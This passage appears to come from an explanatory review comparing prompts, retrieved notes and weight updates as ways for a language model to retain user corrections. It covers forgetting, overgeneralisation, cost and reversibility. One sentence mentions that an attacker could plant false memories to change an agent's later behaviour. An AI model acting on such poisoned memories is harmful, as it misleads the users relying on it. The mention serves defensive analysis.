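A correction stored in a model's weights doesn't have to be retrieved, but later training can overwrite it. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) directly compared storing information in prompts, retrieved notes and weights, using facts about users instead of corrections. The data covered eight users, each with more than a hundred conversation sessions.

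After every session, Qwen3.5-9B extracted the important facts as short notes. In the weight-based version, the researchers used these notes to write practice questions. They trained an adapter for each user by self-distillation, with recent notes in the teacher's prompt.

The researchers asked each question right after the user gave the answer, and again up to 80 sessions later. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

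| Where the facts were stored | At once | 80 sessions later |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved notes | 47.8 | 40.1 |
| Weights | 59.9 | 32.4 |

Updating the weights worked better than retrieval for roughly the first 20 sessions, and retrieval worked better after that. Putting all the notes in the prompt gave 51.9 percent accuracy at first, but accuracy fell sharply once the relevant session no longer fitted in the prompt. The training method also mattered a great deal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice questions reached only 36.9 percent, even on new facts.

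The adapters' training included questions that could not be answered from the user's history, where the right response was to decline. 100 sessions later, the model still declined these questions correctly, but its accuracy on every other kind of question had fallen sharply. So a general habit outlasted the particular facts. If corrections behave the same way, the engineer's model could keep converting units after forgetting which client had asked for it.

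Training on corrections can also damage unrelated skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning as improving later performance while preserving useful existing abilities. The available results are fairly reassuring. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral 3 14B on feedback from real users, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 0.11 points. But the smaller Qwen3-4B lost some ability in mathematics and coding when Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it on user conversations.

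Both results come from a single round of training. Li and colleagues also tried two rounds on MemoryBench, and performance on new tasks improved after each. The second round used comments on the updated model's own answers. A deployed model would need far more rounds to absorb new corrections every week. Fang and colleagues note that methods that edit individual facts directly in the weights begin to degrade the model after thousands of edits.

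### How far a correction spreads

A correction that lasts can still cause trouble if the model applies it in the wrong place. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, called this overgeneralisation and measured it with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half, and GPT-4 generated the rest. One was an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet.

They tested each piece of feedback on three kinds of request:

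- In-scope requests are ones where it applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- Near-scope requests look similar but should not change, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
- Out-of-scope requests are unrelated, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began.

For the metric rule, next month's report for the metric client is in scope, a report for the American client is near scope, and a cake recipe is out of scope. An email to the metric client about a site visit is harder to classify, because the engineer mentioned only reports.

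Their training method, C3PO, starts from a single comment. GPT-4 writes in-scope and near-scope requests, and the researchers add unrelated ones from an existing collection. The model answers all of them normally and then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ L_SFT(near-scope).

The first part uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the revised answer more likely relative to the original one. The other two are ordinary fine-tuning on the model's original answers, so that it keeps behaving as before where the feedback doesn't apply. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour.

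Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO and several alternatives on Mistral 7B. The first score in the table measures how much better the model followed the feedback on in-scope requests (ideally 1). The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed on near-scope and out-of-scope requests (ideally 0).

| Method | Change where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
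| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about its relevance | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Fine-tuning on revised and unchanged answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| DPO on in-scope requests only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Here, feedback in the prompt spread almost as far as it did with the worst training method, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply the feedback only where it was relevant. Overgeneralisation is often seen as a risk of changing the weights, and this result shows that it can also happen without changing them. Among the training methods, those that included examples of unchanged behaviour spread the feedback least.

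The result for prompts may be out of date, because Mistral 7B is a small model from 2023. A current model could be much better at recognising that a rule about one client's reports doesn't apply to a recipe. C3PO also relied on GPT-4, a stronger model, to decide which requests each comment applied to.

SLIFT builds on this work by separating requirements from preferences before training. Its program needs to see the original request to do this well, because the same words can be a requirement in one task and a preference in another. "Use metres" is a requirement if the engineer asked for a report that meets a metric building standard, but a preference if the request didn't mention units. When Li and colleagues had the program classify each part of a comment without the request, Ministral's average score on MemoryBench fell from 53.22 to 50.74, the largest drop among the five changes they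 tried.

Training the rule into a personal adapter, like those of Fang and colleagues, instead of into shared weights would at least limit such mistakes to one user.

### What each route costs

A single note adds very little computation. If the metric rule takes 20 tokens and the engineer requests 1,000 reports, the model processes 20,000 extra tokens in total. The overhead becomes significant when hundreds of notes accumulate and the program must either include them all or search for the right ones. Stephan and colleagues add that a long list of rules makes it harder to identify which ones apply to a given request.

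Memory systems can also be slow. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to store the material for one MemoryBench example. Mem0 could not process the longest inputs in a reasonable time, so Ai and colleagues have no results for it on two groups of tasks.

When a model learns by updating its weights, most of the processing happens before the first question. For their eight users, Fang and colleagues processed about 108 million tokens to prepare practice questions, compared with about 21 million to keep the searchable notes up to date. Answering each question then took about a fifth as many input tokens with the updated weights as with retrieval from the notes.

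By their estimate, it takes about 600 questions before using the weights requires fewer total tokens than putting the whole history in the prompt, and on the order of 100,000 before it requires fewer than retrieval. These totals include the extra preparation but not the training itself. Using the weights did not reduce computing time compared with retrieval. Answering the test questions took 1.0 GPU-hours with the weights and 0.9 with retrieved notes.

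### Undoing a correction

If the client decides it wants feet after all, the engineer can delete the saved note. In a continuing conversation, both the old and new instructions stay in the prompt, and the model has to infer that only the new one applies.

Deleting a note may not be enough if the agent has already acted on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how errors get copied in an agent's memory when the agent uses a stored entry, saves a record of what it did, and later draws on that record. The engineer could delete the metric rule and still have a dozen saved reports in metres for the agent to imitate. Tayal and colleagues also warn that an attacker could insert false memories that change an agent's behaviour in later sessions.

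Changes to weights are easy to reverse if each correction has its own adapter, because removing the adapter restores the earlier model exactly. Stephan and colleagues trained adapters for individual comments and added them together in pairs. Across ten pairs, the model followed both comments about as well as it followed each one alone. They did not test larger combinations, in which adapters might interfere with one another.

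A single adapter trained on everything a user has ever said is much harder to edit, because the developer cannot remove one session from it and has to train the new fact over the old one. Fang and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by having the model practise its earlier answers, but this also re-taught facts that were no longer true, which can make old corrections harder to replace.

Every method did poorly on the benchmark's questions about facts that had changed. The model answered 29.8 percent correctly with the information stored in its weights, 26.6 percent with retrieved notes, and 18.1 percent with all the notes in the prompt. Even with perfect notes from the benchmark's creators, it answered only 57.4 percent correctly. There were only 94 such questions, but the results suggest that editing a note doesn't ensure that the model will use the new version.

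### Combining notes and weights

Self-distillation and vSFT both start with comments in the prompt and use training to transfer their effect to the weights. Fang and colleagues instead kept both the notes and the adapter in use. The model first answers with the adapter, and a checker then compares that answer with the notes. If the notes contradict the answer or don't support it, the original model writes a new one from the notes.

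This raised accuracy from 59.9 percent with weights alone to 66.1 percent. About two thirds of the gain came from questions with no recorded answer, which the combined system answered correctly 99.4 percent of the time. Accuracy rose on five of the six types of question but fell from 76.0 to 66.1 percent on questions involving conflicting memories. For the engineer, such a check could stop the model from inventing a units rule for a client that never stated one.

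The check works only if the notes are consistent. When the notes kept both old and new versions of a fact, a third of the checks ended in a conflict. Merging outdated notes into the current ones reduced this to about one percent.

A combined system also has to decide which feedback is worth keeping. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small model that learns from its users while in use. The system first checks whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. Only clear verdicts receive a score, from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for an exactly right one.

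Fang and colleagues give conflicting advice on what to train into the weights. Based on their results on forgetting, they suggest training on recent sessions and using retrieval for older ones. In their conclusion, they instead recommend notes for recent information and weights for knowledge that recurs or that many users share. The second arrangement fits their cost estimates better, because one client's choice of units will never come up 100,000 times, but a reminder to state the units at all might if thousands of engineers give it.
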